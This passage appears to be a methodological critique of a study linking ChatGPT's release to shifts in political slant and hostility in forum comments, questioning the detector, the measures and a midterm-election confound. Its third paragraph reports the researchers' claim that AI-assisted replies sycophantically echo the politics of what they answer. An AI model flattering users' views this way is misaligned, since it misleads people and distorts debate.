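Both false dates produced effects as large as the real one, in the opposite direction, though the researchers took them as evidence that polarisation wasn't already rising. In every row, the large change is in the year that overlaps with the sorting period, and users look most liberal in the months used to label them. Sorting users by comments from before both years would be a better test.

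The same drift could explain why the effect was about four times as large among less active liberals. The researchers attribute this difference to greater use of ChatGPT, partly because these users' comments seemed to get longer. But the comments became slightly shorter in the ChatGPT year, and seem to have lengthened only when that change is compared with the previous year's drop of about three words. Less active users are also more likely to be mislabeled as liberal, because the label is based on only a handful of comments.

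Nobody knows which comments ChatGPT helped to write, so the researchers used an older AI detector and treated the 30% of comments it rated least likely to be human as assisted. The detector gave comments an average chance of only 29% of being human, even though nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT's release. Replies classed as assisted leaned towards the politics of what they were answering, which the researchers interpret as a sign of sycophancy, but the weakness of the detector makes this finding uncertain too.

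The fall in hostility is more convincing because it happened in the ChatGPT year itself, after a flat year. The researchers measured hostility by how close a comment's words were in meaning to "hate", which is a looser measure than counting insults aimed at another participant. The score fell by about 0.004, or 3% to 4% of a standard deviation. Toxicity fell by about 0.002, which was significant only at the 10% level. Half of all comments already scored below about 0.003 for toxicity, so a tiny change is enough to move a typical comment to the least toxic fifth, which is how the researchers describe the effect.

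ChatGPT may not have caused even this. The US midterm elections were on 8 November 2022, so the campaign took up most of the "before" period and none of the "after" period. There were no midterms the previous year. The checks with false dates cover political slant but not hostility, so they don't rule out that people calmed down after the vote.

Hostility fell most among the most active users, whose comments showed little sign of AI assistance. The researchers suggest that polite AI-written comments changed the forum's norms and that other people followed. This is plausible because people readily copy the tone around them, but the end of an election campaign would also calm people who never used ChatGPT. Comparing these results with the forum's comments from the winter after the 2018 midterms, before ChatGPT existed, would help show which explanation is right.
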